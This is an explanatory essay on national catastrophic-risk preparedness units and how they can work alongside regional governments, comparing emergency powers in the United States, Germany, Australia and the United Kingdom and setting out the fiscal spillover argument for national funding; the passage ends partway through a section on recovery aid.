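# Central Preparedness Units for Catastrophic Risk in Federal and Decentralised States

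## What is a central preparedness unit, and what does it have to work alongside?

A central preparedness unit is a national body that assesses catastrophic risks, plans for them or coordinates preparation for them. These risks include a severe pandemic, a failure of the electricity grid that lasts for weeks, and the loss of harvests across much of the world. Storms and viruses cross regional borders, and a large enough event exceeds what any one regional or local government can handle. But in many countries these governments largely control the hospitals, the police, the building codes and the funds for rebuilding, so a central unit has to work with them to prepare.

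Hurricane Helene, a recent example, crossed several states in the south-eastern United States in September 2024. In Asheville, North Carolina, it broke supply lines and filled the water system with sediment, leaving residents without safe drinking water for nearly two months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in December 2025 that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent in the Army Corps of Engineers and the Environmental Protection Agency to help test and filter the water. FEMA issued 1,017 work orders to other federal agencies for Helene alone. North Carolina had a standing agreement to borrow people and equipment from other states, but FEMA officials told GAO that a storm hitting several states at once can quickly exhaust state and local capacity even where such agreements exist.

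### The four phases, and who carries them out

Emergency managers divide their work into four phases. Mitigation is action before an event that makes it less likely or less harmful. *4 Phases of a Comprehensive Emergency Management Program*, a guide from Pendleton County, Kentucky, gives the example of keeping new houses out of floodplains. Preparedness covers the plans, stocks, training and exercises that make a good response possible. Response is the work during and just after the event, including rescue, medical care, shelter and clearing roads. Recovery means rebuilding and restoring services. The phases overlap, since the way a town rebuilds after one flood affects how much damage the next one does.

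All four phases are usually regional responsibilities. In the United States, state emergency management agencies lead every phase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (2026). Canada's provinces and territories each have an office that coordinates all four, as a Canadian official explained at a workshop recorded in the Forum of Federations' *Emergency Management in Federal Countries* (2015). *Principles of best practice strategic crisis management arrangements for catastrophic disasters* (Eburn and Gissing, 2024) describes Australia's states and territories as holding primary responsibility for preparation, response and recovery, while the national government contributes money and, often, the defence force. Mitigation tends to be the most local phase. *An Elected Officials Guide to Emergency Management* (2023), from NEMA,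 the association of US state emergency managers, recommends incentives for communities to adopt and enforce good building codes, which suggests that a national office cannot simply write them.

National governments do most of their spending after a disaster. According to GAO, FEMA awarded just under $15 billion through its three main preparedness grants from 2014 to 2024. In fiscal year 2025 alone, it committed more than $16.6 billion to Hurricanes Helene and Milton and the Los Angeles wildfires.

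FEMA, the best-known central body in this field, began partly as a way of making central intervention less necessary. President Jimmy Carter's reorganisation created it in 1979 to bring scattered federal work on all four phases under one official. The reorganisation also laid the ground for what practitioners call an all-hazards approach, which means planning for every kind of threat within one system instead of building a separate system for each. *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of a US House of Representatives select committee on Hurricane Katrina, lists among the founding principles that the federal government should keep its own interventions small by emphasising mitigation and state and local preparedness.

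### Federal, devolved and decentralised states

How firmly the regions hold these responsibilities depends on the kind of state. "Region" here means any level of government directly below the national one that has its own powers. In a federal system, the constitution divides powers between the national government and the regions, so the national legislature cannot take a region's powers away by ordinary law. The United States, Canada, Australia, Germany and India are federal. In a devolved system, such as that of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the national parliament has given regions powers by ordinary law and could legally take them back. In a merely decentralised state, local or regional authorities run services, but the national government keeps the power to make law and usually the power to instruct those authorities. In France, for example, a prefect in each department answers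 to the national government.

The difference matters most to a central unit when a region refuses to cooperate. In a decentralised state, a minister can often overrule the refusal. In a devolved state, the national parliament could override it by passing a law, though this would cause political damage. In a federation, the constitution may leave the national government with only money and persuasion, apart from emergency powers, which vary considerably between countries.

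Cyclone Tracy devastated Darwin on Christmas Day 1974 and left the local administration unable to function. The Australian government ran the response without any specific legislation, which it could do easily because the Northern Territory did not yet govern itself. Eburn and Gissing think the national government might have to lead again if a similar storm struck a state or territory today, but its authority would be much less clear.

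The Forum of Federations, an international network for federal countries, warns that divided powers can produce overlapping mandates, and that fragmentation can paralyse a federal system when an emergency requires quick action. The usual argument for regional responsibility is subsidiarity, the principle that a task belongs to the lowest level of government able to do it. Local crews arrive first and know the area. A FEMA course on the National Response Framework, the general US guide to disaster response, teaches a similar principle, that incidents should be managed at the "lowest possible jurisdictional level", with additional support when needed.

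Subsidiarity leaves a task to the lower level of government only if that level is able to do it. Someone who accepts the principle can therefore still favour a central unit for whatever the regions cannot do, although people sometimes treat subsidiarity as an argument against national bodies as such. The case for a central unit then depends on evidence about particular tasks.

### Asking upwards for help

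In practice, subsidiarity produces a bottom-up model, in which each level of government handles an emergency until it is overwhelmed and then asks the next level for help. Public Safety Canada's *Responding to Emergency Events* describes this sequence for Canada. Hospitals, fire departments, police and municipalities respond first. They turn to the province or territory if they need help, and the province or territory turns to the federal government if the emergency exceeds its capacity.

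The American process has more steps. When a city or county cannot cope, the governor can declare a state emergency, which releases state money and staff and allows the state to request help from other states. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, to which all 50 states belong, the affected state makes a request, other states offer help, the two sides sign an agreement, and the receiving state later reimburses the sender. Between January 2024 and May 2025, 15,146 people went on 541 missions to 24 states under the compact. If that help is not enough, state and local officials assess the damage, sometimes jointly with FEMA over several weeks, and the governor asks the President for a major disaster declaration. The President decides after FEMA makes a recommendation.

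This model works for most emergencies. The Congressional Research Service reports that US state and local authorities managed 28,469 incidents in fiscal year 2025. Over the same period, governors made 439 emergency or disaster declarations and the President declared 61 major disasters, roughly one for every 470 incidents. In Canada, more than 90 percent of emergencies need no direct federal involvement, according to Public Safety Canada's *National Emergency Response System*. A central unit that disrupted these arrangements to prepare for rare events would probably do more harm than good. However, these figures are very weak evidence of how well the model would handle a catastrophe, because nearly all the incidents they cover are of the kind it suits.

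*A Failure of Initiative* calls the arrangement a "pull" system, because help arrives only if a state can work out what it lacks and ask Washington for it. The alternative is a "push" system, in which the national government sends help without waiting for a request.

### What a catastrophe takes away

Disaster researchers use "catastrophe" for something different in kind from a large disaster. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, who founded the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, drew the line in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (2000), and after Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in 2005 he returned to it in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. He gives six criteria:

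1. Most or all of a community's buildings suffer heavy damage, usually including the bases of the emergency services. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 percent of homes on St. Croix, so people could not move in with relatives nearby. The Mexico City earthquake of 1985, a major disaster, destroyed less than 2 percent of the housing stock.
2. Local officials cannot do their usual work, often well into the recovery period, because they are dead, injured or cut off from the people they serve. In some Indonesian towns the 2004 tsunami killed practically all the medical staff.
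3. Nearby communities cannot help. The same event has often hit them too, and they may compete for the same outside aid.
4. Most everyday functions stop at once, among them work, schools, power, water, telephones and transport. After the Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles in 1994, by contrast, 12,000 people went to the racetrack that afternoon.
5. National news media cover the event at greater length and with less checking, partly because local outlets are down, and rumours spread further.
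6. National leaders become directly involved in the politics of the event, and a symbolic visit no longer satisfies anyone.

Quarantelli worked mainly from hurricanes and earthquakes, and his list fits other catastrophes unevenly. A pandemic does not destroy buildings, and a global crop failure might leave local officials unharmed but with very little food to distribute. If we keep only the parts of the list that carry over best, a catastrophe is an event so large that local government cannot do its usual work and neighbouring areas cannot help.

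Australia's official definition instead describes a catastrophic disaster as one beyond "our current arrangements, thinking, experience and imagination". Eburn and Gissing infer that an event, however big, was not a catastrophe if the plan worked and everyone behaved roughly as expected. On this view, whether an event is a catastrophe depends on preparation as well as on the hazard. This makes it hard to judge a central unit, because its best successes would look like ordinary disasters.

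Katrina shows why the bottom-up model fails at this scale. The storm affected nearly 93,000 square miles across several states, about the area of Great Britain, according to the White House's *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*. Under the bottom-up model, a town has to work out what it needs and then ask for it. *A Failure of Initiative* found that the destruction of local governments' entire emergency management infrastructure often paralysed their command, and the storm had also wrecked the communications they needed to request help. The small cities of southern Mississippi would normally have turned to New Orleans, the nearest big city, but some 80 percent of it was under water.

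National agencies also do not necessarily have information that local officials lack. A week after Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, FEMA and its partners had no information on the state of more than half of the island's 69 hospitals, according to the agency's own review (Virginia Gazette, 2018).

Quarantelli held that planning from the ground up, already good practice for disasters, is "even better for catastrophes". He doubted that command-and-control worked well in either, and he did not think the national government should take charge of everything in a catastrophe. Katrina undermines the assumption that help can wait for a request, but it leaves open who should give orders once the help arrives.

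### Five tasks for a central unit

A "central unit" can be a dozen analysts in a prime minister's office or an agency with warehouses and rescue teams. Governments may give it one or more of five tasks: assessing risk, setting standards, funding, coordinating, and operating its own forces. FEMA does all five. Each task requires something different from the regions, so whether a central unit can work alongside regional responsibilities depends on the task.

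Assessing risk means working out which events to prepare for and how far existing capacity falls short. It takes no power away from anyone, so the difficulty is getting honest and comparable information. US states that want certain federal grants must assess themselves every year using FEMA's standardised wording. GAO reviewed the 2024 assessments of ten states hit by recent disasters and found that they said they could meet between 12 and 90 percent of their response targets. However, states choose their own targets, so a state with a low score may have set higher ones. Even after years of collecting such figures, a central unit might not be able to tell from them which regions would fail in a catastrophe.

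Standards for terminology, training and radio compatibility let people from different places work together. They also constrain the regions, and a national government without the power to impose them can make them a condition of funding. From fiscal year 2005, the US government required state and local governments to adopt its National Incident Management System, a shared template for running a response, in order to receive federal preparedness grants. Such standards succeed only if regions change how they operate and not just their paperwork.

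Regional governments can depend on national funding more than its legal form suggests. Six states told GAO that FEMA grants paid for between 42 and 74 percent of their emergency management workforce. Across the states with available figures, the federal share of the state emergency management agency's budget ranges from zero to 99.4 percent. A state may have full legal responsibility for preparedness and still be unable to carry it out without national money. Funding is therefore the easiest task to combine with regional powers in law, but withdrawing it is risky.

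Coordination means aligning the work of bodies that do not take orders from one another. Australia's National Coordination Mechanism does this by grouping governments, companies and charities by field. Each group has a lead, and a central hub resolves conflicts between groups without commanding any of them. Many governments set up a coordinating body only once a crisis has begun. The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* cites a 2021 survey in which over a third of the responding countries had created a special unit or coordinator at the centre of government for COVID-19. The OECD also found that temporary structures set up during the pandemic improved communication across sectors but blurred who was responsible for what. A unit that has settled its relationships with other bodies before a crisis should face less of this confusion, though it still depends on their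 willingness to be coordinated.

A central unit with its own forces can send help when a region has exhausted its own resources. FEMA has search-and-rescue teams, supplies of food and water, and management teams that deploy at short notice. Even a state that rated its own capacity as high told GAO that it still draws on federal ambulances and rescue crews. National teams can act where local government has collapsed, but where it has not, they and the people already in charge have to agree whose instructions to follow. National teams can also run out. In 2017 a run of hurricanes and wildfires overwhelmed FEMA's workforce. Eburn and Gissing recount that the agency sent out many unqualified and inexperienced staff, which further complicated the response.

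## Who holds which emergency powers in federal and devolved states?

A central unit's own authority depends on the powers of its national government. The United States, Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom all leave most emergencies to regional and local authorities. They differ in what the national government may do before a region asks for help and in whom it may give orders to.

| Country | Who is responsible for the four phases | What the national government may do unasked | Whom it may order |
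|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The states, with federal aid on request | Declare an emergency where the main responsibility is federal; coordinate its own agencies | Federal agencies, but not state officials |
| Germany | The Länder in peacetime; the federation for protecting civilians in war | Send federal police and troops if a disaster threatens more than one Land | In that case, Land governments, to lend police to other Länder |
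| Australia | The states and territories, except in federal fields such as offshore waters | Declare a national emergency, normally after consulting the affected states | Its own departments; the states only where a specific law allows it, as in biosecurity |
| United Kingdom | UK departments for England and for matters kept at UK level; devolved governments for the rest | Lead on UK-level matters, such as Great Britain's electricity supply | Its own departments; devolved governments only through legislation or emergency regulations |

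### United States: the governor's request and its exceptions

American states and tribes request federal disaster aid under the Stafford Act, which provides for two kinds of presidential declaration. A major disaster declaration can release the full range of federal aid, including money for rebuilding. An emergency declaration releases a narrower range, meant to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe. According to FEMA's training page *Stafford Act*, the President may declare a major disaster only when a governor or tribal chief executive requests it and certifies that the event has overwhelmed both the state or tribal government and local governments. The President has full discretion to refuse, according to the Alabama Emergency Management Agency's *Stafford Act Declaration Process*. Major disaster aid therefore requires the agreement of both the President and the governor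 or tribal chief executive, who may belong to opposing parties.

The Act lets the President declare an emergency without a governor's request when the main responsibility is federal. Section 501(b), as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), covers any subject over which the United States has "exclusive or preeminent responsibility and authority", and requires the President to consult the governor if practicable. After the 1995 bombing of a federal office building in Oklahoma City, for instance, the President declared first an emergency and then a major disaster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). This power applies only to emergencies, so a President can send help at once but must wait for a governor's request before opening the larger programme of major disaster aid.

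The definitions of "major disaster" and "emergency" affect which catastrophes can receive a federal declaration. In the 1970s both included any "other catastrophe", and President Carter declared emergencies over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York and the arrival of Cuban refugees in Florida. In 1988 Congress limited major disasters to natural catastrophes and to fires, floods and explosions of any cause. It kept the definition of an emergency broad, but the President can still refuse a request, as George H. W. Bush refused Alaska's after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989. Every state received a major disaster declaration for COVID-19. On a plain reading, a cyberattack that cut off power for weeks would not qualify as a major disaster unless it also caused a fire, flood or explosion, although the President could still declare an emergency.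 A pandemic that began with an engineered virus might also fall outside the definition of a major disaster.

FEMA can also work outside the Act, and it did so eleven times in 2022 and 2023. An early case was the heat wave and drought of 1980, which killed more than a thousand people. President Carter turned down Missouri's request for a major disaster declaration but told FEMA's director to coordinate help from other agencies. One of them, an antipoverty agency, paid for fans, air conditioners and electricity bills. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014, President Obama appointed a FEMA coordinator in Dallas, where a hospital had diagnosed the first US case. FEMA also led planning in case the virus reached Mexico or Central America and threatened to cross the US border.

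Presidential directives govern this work. Under one that George W. Bush issued, the Secretary of Homeland Security must coordinate federal resources if any of four conditions holds:

- another federal agency asks for help;
- overwhelmed state and local authorities ask for it;
- more than one federal agency has become substantially involved;
- the President orders it.

Only one of the four depends on a request from a state, so the national government can organise its own side of a response without waiting for a governor. Organising that side would be a large part of a central unit's work.

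The anthrax attacks of 2001 showed why someone needs to decide beforehand who will lead a response. Letters containing anthrax killed five people and made 22 ill. At the Senate, the Capitol Police managed the first days without a proper command structure, and the police board then hired an outside consultant as incident commander. Most participants did not know that the existing federal plan could have helped them. A 2016 directive tries to prevent this confusion by having the President name a lead federal agency, or the agencies agree on one. FEMA may support the lead agency, which normally reimburses it, but FEMA can reduce its help to protect its legal duties. This makes it a less dependable coordinator in years with many declared disasters. Its capacity has also been in doubt since 2025, when the Trump administration began to shift more of the work to the states.

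The US federal government leads the response from the start in a few fields, including oil spills. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, Coast Guard Admiral Thad Allen took charge as national commander under federal oil spill law. This federally directed approach clashed with the bottom-up approach used in ordinary disasters. Allen warned afterwards that trying to reconcile the two during a major disaster would probably make the response worse, and he wanted the law to resolve the conflict beforehand.

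Even where the federal government leads, its power over state officials is limited. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot compel state officers to carry out a federal programme. A US central unit could direct federal agencies if the President backed it, but it would have to persuade or pay the states to cooperate.

### Germany: the cause of the disaster decides

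German law divides responsibility by the cause of the emergency. The federation protects civilians against the dangers of war (*Zivilschutz*, or civil protection). The 16 Länder deal with floods, fires, industrial accidents and other peacetime disasters (*Katastrophenschutz*, or disaster control), each under its own laws. bpb's *Bevölkerungsschutz* (2026), an issue of the federal civic education agency's magazine, explains that most of the operational work falls to rural districts and large cities. The head of a district usually decides whether a disaster exists. The district can then seize property, order evacuations and compel people to help, which are some of the strongest peacetime emergency powers in Germany.

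This division fits badly with an all-hazards approach. Protecting the population during a three-week power cut is a federal task if an enemy causes it in a war, but a task for the Länder if a storm causes it, even though the same hospitals run out of diesel. German officials use the term *Bevölkerungsschutz* (protection of the population) for both tasks. But Hermes (2022), in *Zum Ausbau der Kompetenzen des Bundesamtes für Bevölkerungsschutz und Katastrophenhilfe*, points out that the constitution contains no such category. In his view, a power to protect people from danger of any origin would have no limits and would be useless for dividing tasks between the federation and the Länder.

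The federal office in this field is the Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz und Katastrophenhilfe (BBK), the Federal Office of Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance. Parliament created it in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the great floods of 2002, to improve cooperation in large emergencies. The government assured parliament at the time that the Länder would keep all their responsibilities. In 2021 a new governing coalition promised to develop the BBK into a *Zentralstelle*, or central office, a type of federal authority with a special constitutional status. Lawyers in the parliament's own research service then examined whether this was possible. Their paper, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Zentralstellen nach Art. 87 Abs. 1 Satz 2 GG und das Bundesamt* (2022), concludes that it would take a constitutional amendment. The argument goes as follows:

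1. Under Articles 30 and 83 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, public administration is normally a task for the Länder, even when they are carrying out federal laws. The federation may run its own administration only where the Basic Law provides for it.
2. Article 87(1) provides for central offices, whose distinctive task is to coordinate the work of the federation and the Länder. Two exist, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the domestic intelligence service. Most constitutional lawyers accept that parliament may let a central office give instructions to Land authorities, and both of these offices have such a power.
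3. Article 87(1) also lists the fields in which central offices may exist. They are police information, criminal policing, and the collection of material on threats to the constitutional order and on violence that endangers Germany's foreign interests. The list is exhaustive and does not include disasters. Parliament could not have made the BBK a central office in 2004, and it still cannot do so by ordinary law.
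4. A second article stands in the way. Article 73(1) no. 10 lets the federal parliament legislate on cooperation between the federation and the Länder, but only in the same fields. If parliament amended Article 87 alone, it could create the office but could not regulate by law how the Länder must work with it.
5. Without these amendments, the federation can neither pass a law that obliges the Länder to cooperate with the BBK nor give them instructions. Cooperation remains basically voluntary.

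The lawyers noted that German constitutional law requires the federation and the Länder to show each other consideration, so a Land is not completely free to refuse cooperation. However, the Federal Constitutional Court finds a breach only if one side abuses its rights or indefensibly disregards the other's interests. A Land that simply declined to share its figures on emergency stocks would probably not have breached this duty.

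Georg Hermes, a law professor in Frankfurt, reached the same conclusion two months later in an opinion for the parliamentary group of the Free Democrats, a party in the coalition that had made the promise. He cites the research service's paper, so the two documents are not fully independent, but neither concludes that an ordinary law would be enough, which would have been easier for the coalition. The least settled point is step 2, since some scholars deny that a central office may give instructions to the Länder. Hermes took a more restrictive view in an earlier legal commentary, but he now argues that the constitution would not need special provisions for central offices if they could only moderate voluntary cooperation.

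Hermes also explains why an agreement cannot replace the missing power. The Federal Constitutional Court generally forbids "mixed administration", so each level must do its own tasks with its own staff, money and organisation. Consent from everyone involved does not make a violation lawful, so the Länder could not contractually create a joint headquarters in which federal officials shared decisions about peacetime disasters, even if all 16 wanted one. They may exchange information, consult and align their plans, as long as nobody's powers shift.

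Within these limits, the federation and the Länder have a joint situation centre at the BBK, which monitors events around the clock and arranges the loan of resources. The federation can coordinate relief measures if Länder ask, but they must agree on which ones. In 2022 the two levels set up a joint competence centre by administrative agreement, to share information and advise crisis staffs. The federation also carries out risk analyses with the Länder and reports on them to parliament. These have covered a pandemic of a fictional SARS virus (2012), a release from a nuclear power station (2015) and a drought (2018). National exercises have rehearsed a large winter power failure, an influenza pandemic and a gas shortage. The federation pays for equipment and medical units with a wartime purpose, and the Länder use them in peacetime disasters.

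The weakness of this arrangement is that, as Hermes writes, the federation regularly lacks the information it needs to advise on and steer resources in special situations. He gives reserves of medical supplies during COVID-19 as an example. A central unit that is allowed to study any catastrophe but cannot require anyone to report their stocks will produce good scenarios, but it will estimate poorly how well the country could cope with them.

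During a disaster, Article 35 of the Basic Law gives the federation somewhat more power. A Land can request federal police, troops and other help. If the danger threatens more than one Land, the federal government may send police and troops without a request and may instruct Land governments to lend police to one another. It must end these measures when the danger is over, or earlier if the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Land governments, demands it. The Länder remain responsible for disaster control throughout. German law has no peacetime equivalent of the Spanish rule that lets the national interior minister take over an emergency.

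The short amendment that Hermes drafted would add protection of the population to the lists in Articles 73 and 87. The Länder would keep disaster control, but a federal law could require them to supply information or support, and the BBK could make decisions that bind them within that law. The obstacle is political, because an amendment needs two-thirds majorities in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, so most of the governments that would lose freedom of action would have to vote for it. According to bpb, resistance from the Länder was the main reason the constitutional reforms of the 2000s did not move any of these powers to the federation. The pact on civil protection that the Bundesministerium des Innern (2026) presented in May 2026 includes a new steering staff for civil defence, which is already a federal task.

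### Australia: an implied power and a national declaration

Australia's constitution does not list disasters among the subjects on which the federal parliament may legislate. The national government (the Commonwealth) still leads in its own fields. Eburn and Gissing mention offshore waters, a search and rescue region of 53 million square kilometres, Kakadu National Park, and cyberattacks on telecommunications. The Commonwealth had no general emergency law for bushfires, floods and storms on land until 2020. During the fires of December 2019, a senator called on the Prime Minister to declare a national emergency. Eburn, a lawyer, explained in *What is a national emergency* (2019), a post on his blog Australian Emergency Law, that no overarching federal law gave such a declaration any meaning.

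The Commonwealth did have an unwritten power, which lawyers call the nationhood power. Australian courts accept that a national government has some authority simply because it is the government of a nation. In the leading case, *Pape v Commissioner of Taxation* (2009), the High Court upheld cash payments to taxpayers during the global financial crisis, reasoning that some responses are "peculiarly within the capacity and resources of the Commonwealth Government". Eburn, in *Federal Parliament passes the National Emergency Declaration Bill 2020* (Australian Emergency Law, 2020), applies this test to a disaster that is truly national in character or impact.

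It is unclear how far the test would extend. Paying a bonus to taxpayers displaces no state official, but taking charge of an evacuation would displace a state's police and fire services. *Pape* therefore gives a central unit a fair argument for federal spending and help in a catastrophe, but a much weaker one for federal command.

The federal response to Cyclone Tracy, which included moving residents to other parts of the country, is a poor precedent for federal command of a disaster response, because the Northern Territory did not yet govern itself. It has governed itself since 1978, but under an ordinary federal law, so the federal parliament could still override it. Queensland, as a state, has stronger constitutional protection. If a cyclone wrecked Cairns and its local administration, the federal government would need Queensland's consent, a relevant federal statute or an untested use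 of the nationhood power to take command.

In response to the fires, the Australian Parliament passed the *National Emergency Declaration Act 2020*. The Governor-General may declare a national emergency if the Prime Minister is satisfied that an event has caused or is likely to cause nationally significant harm. The Prime Minister must also be satisfied that at least one of four further grounds applies: all the affected states and territories have requested a declaration, a request is impracticable, the emergency affects Commonwealth interests, or a declaration is "appropriate" given the nature of the emergency and the severity of the harm. The last ground is so broad that no state can block a declaration. The Prime Minister must consult the affected governments unless they have requested the declaration or consultation is impracticable. A declaration lasts up to three months, and the Governor-General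 can extend it repeatedly, by up to three months at a time.

A declaration gives the Commonwealth narrower powers than the Act's title suggests. It activates powers in existing federal laws on matters such as airport curfews, fuel emergencies, medicines, telecommunications and social security payments. Ministers may relax federal paperwork rules, such as those on signatures and witnesses, and the Prime Minister may require the heads of federal departments and others to provide information. State laws continue to apply wherever they can operate alongside the Act, which does not place state emergency services under a federal commander. The declaration mainly speeds up what the Commonwealth could already do in its own fields. That may still matter greatly in a long fuel shortage, when those fields would be central to the response.

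Disease is different because the federal parliament has a specific law for it, the Biosecurity Act 2015. Declaring a human biosecurity emergency under the Act gives the federal Health Minister extensive powers, and Australian Emergency Law's *What is a national emergency* (2020) concludes that the Commonwealth can direct the states where the Act provides for it. Federal law also prevails over an inconsistent state law. Eburn cautions that the states still run the hospitals and employ the doctors and nurses. A federal minister could legally give an order but would depend on state employees to carry it out.

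### United Kingdom: a lead department for each risk

The United Kingdom divides responsibility for emergencies by territory and subject. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland manage emergencies in devolved fields such as health, flooding and schools. The UK government manages emergencies in those fields for England, and in "reserved" matters, which Parliament has not devolved. For the emergencies that the UK government manages, its *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2023) assigns each type to a lead government department or other public body, which must identify and assess the risk, try to prevent it, prepare for it, and coordinate any national response and recovery. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, decides which body leads on each type.

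Different departments can lead the response to an emergency and the recovery from it. When the 2023 list came out, the environment department led the response to floods in England, and the department for housing and communities led the recovery. The Scottish and Welsh governments and the Northern Ireland Executive led both for floods in their own territories. For an infectious disease, the health department leads in England and each devolved government leads in its own territory.

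This produces a long list of leaders for an event that disrupts many services at once, such as a severe solar storm, which can damage electricity grids over a very large area. The Met Office, the national weather service, assesses the risk. One department leads on satellites, another on aviation and a third on the electricity network of Great Britain, while the Northern Ireland Executive leads on the network there. Energy supply in Great Britain is a UK-level task, but dealing with the effect of a power failure on schools is devolved. A lead department must work out which others it needs and agree with them on who does what. Under the document, the governments are expected to "work together" in a crisis that crosses internal borders in a devolved field. Parliament could legislate for a devolved field, and ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but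 day-to-day preparation relies on partnership.

The UK's official COVID-19 inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies affecting the whole system of government, according to Markson's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* (2025). The government accepted part of the criticism. *The Little Amber Book*, the UK Government's summary of the crisis handbook it updated in April 2025, puts the Cabinet Office in charge of responding to such crises. For preparedness, however, the government kept the lead departments and left the Cabinet Office in a supporting role. It also merged its planned guidance on catastrophic risks into a wider document about what it expects of lead departments, according to a 2025 UK Government progress report. In a July 2025 parliamentary debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience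 Action Plan*, one speaker objected that so many separate responsibilities lead to an uneven response with nobody taking charge.

This leaves a gap for catastrophic risks, because the office that would lead the response to a whole-system crisis does not lead the preparation for it. The gap would be easier to fix than Germany's problem, since the lead-department rule is an administrative arrangement. The Prime Minister could probably make a central unit responsible for preparation in England and in reserved matters without a new Act. Extending that responsibility to hospitals in Scotland would require the Scottish Government's agreement or a change in the law.

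### Which of the five tasks need new powers?

In all four countries, a central unit can assess risks without any new power if it uses only its own analysts and information that others volunteer. To make regions report their stocks and capacity, it needs a legal power or conditions on funding, such as those attached to American grants. In Germany, a legal duty to report on disaster control would require the constitutional amendment.

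Funding rarely requires new powers. Section 96 of Australia's constitution, for example, allows the federal parliament to give money to the states on terms it chooses. Germany is more restrictive because each level of government has to pay for its own tasks, so federal money reaches disaster control largely through equipment that also has a wartime use. This can work well for ambulances and water purification, which a country needs in both war and peacetime disasters, but a seed reserve against a volcanic winter is harder to justify this way.

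Standards need legislation only if the national government wants to make them binding. A unit that relies on agreement will probably get regions to adopt common terminology and train together fairly easily, but it will find it harder to get them to hold expensive reserves they may never use.

Coordinating national departments requires only the backing of the head of government, as the American and British rules on lead agencies show. Different levels of government can hold joint exercises, share situation reports and write compatible plans by agreement. Relying on agreement does not work when a region refuses or when the governments want to make binding decisions together, which in Germany they may not do even if they all consent.

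National governments can also maintain their own forces under existing law. Germany's federal relief agency, the THW, has about 88,000 volunteers who help the Länder on request. A national government needs new powers to send such forces into a region uninvited in cases that current law does not cover, or to put regional staff under national command.

Existing law therefore allows a central unit to do most of its pre-catastrophe work, at least with willing regions. A duty to share information looks like the best of the missing powers to seek first. It leaves operational decisions with the regions, and without it a central unit cannot identify regions that would need help but have not yet asked for it.

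## Why do catastrophic risks go unowned when mitigation is regional?

A region can have full legal responsibility for mitigation and still have little reason to spend money preparing for catastrophes. Most of the benefit of a flood wall stays in the region that builds it, but a plan for a pandemic or a collapse in food supplies would help people across the country, so the region that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Economists call the rest a spillover, a benefit or harm that falls outside the region that pays for or causes it.

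### The spillover problem

Suppose a measure costs C and brings the whole country a benefit B, of which a share s goes to the region that pays. The country gains if B > C. A region that counts only its own budget and residents gains only if sB > C, that is, if B > C/s. If the benefit lies between C and C/s, the measure is worth its cost to the country but not to the region. This range is widest for small regions.

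Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian charity that campaigns on risks to humanity's long-term future, used Tasmania as its example in a 2023 submission to the federal Department of Home Affairs. A catastrophe plan would benefit all Australians roughly equally, and about 2 percent of them live in Tasmania, so a Tasmanian government that counted only the benefit to Tasmanians would leave out about 98 percent of the total. The charity thought that having and exercising such a plan would probably cost less than A$1 million a year.

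Suppose the plan costs the full A$1 million a year and, as an illustrative figure, is worth A$10 million a year to the country. Tasmania's share of that benefit is A$200,000, so if it paid for the plan alone it would lose A$800,000 a year, while Australia as a whole would be A$9 million better off. Tasmania would have a reason to pay for the plan alone only if it were worth more than A$50 million a year nationally.

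A matching grant, in which the national government pays a fixed fraction of the cost, can close this gap. If the fraction is 1 − s, the region pays only sC. It then gains if sB > sC, which is the same as B > C, so the measure benefits the region exactly when it benefits the country. In the example, the federal government would pay A$980,000 and Tasmania would pay A$20,000 for a benefit of A$200,000. With so large a share, the federal government could just as well write the plan itself, unless Tasmanian officials have local knowledge that the plan needs.

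New South Wales, however, has nearly a third of Australia's population. Its share of the benefit would be about A$3 million, so it could pay the whole cost of the plan and still gain. Spillovers therefore better explain why small regions neglect catastrophes than why large ones do. Large regions may hold back because each hopes that another will pay. Victoria, for example, could copy much of a plan that New South Wales had written.

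The standard form of this reasoning is the economist Wallace Oates's 1972 decentralisation theorem. If regions differ in what they want and there are no spillovers, regional governments do at least as well as a national government that provides the same thing everywhere. *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates 1999) argued that local governments know local preferences and costs that a central agency probably does not. When there are spillovers, the choice depends on whether the loss from uniform national policy exceeds the gain from counting benefits in other regions. By this test, flood walls belong mostly with the regions, because the right height depends on the river. The case for national provision is much stronger for a plan to feed the country after a volcanic winter, because the spillovers are large and regional tastes hardly matter.

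Later work points out that a national government does not have to treat every region alike, so uniformity may be a smaller drawback of centralising than Oates assumed. The greater drawback may be that legislators who spend from a shared national budget have reason to seek projects for their own districts, and a majority may leave the other districts out. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) adds that larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for centralising. If regions already spend more on a public good than the national government would, larger spillovers let everyone benefit more from what their neighbours provide. That condition probably does not hold for catastrophic risks, because regions seem to spend very little on them.

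### Recovery aid

National aid after a disaster gives regions a second reason to underinvest in mitigation. If the national government reimburses a fraction r of disaster spending, called the cost share, a region that prevents reimbursable public losses of L saves only (1 − r)L, because national taxpayers would have paid the rest. With a cost share of 75 percent, the region saves a quarter of the losses it prevents. It therefore comes out ahead only if each dollar it spends on mitigation prevents more than four dollars of these losses.

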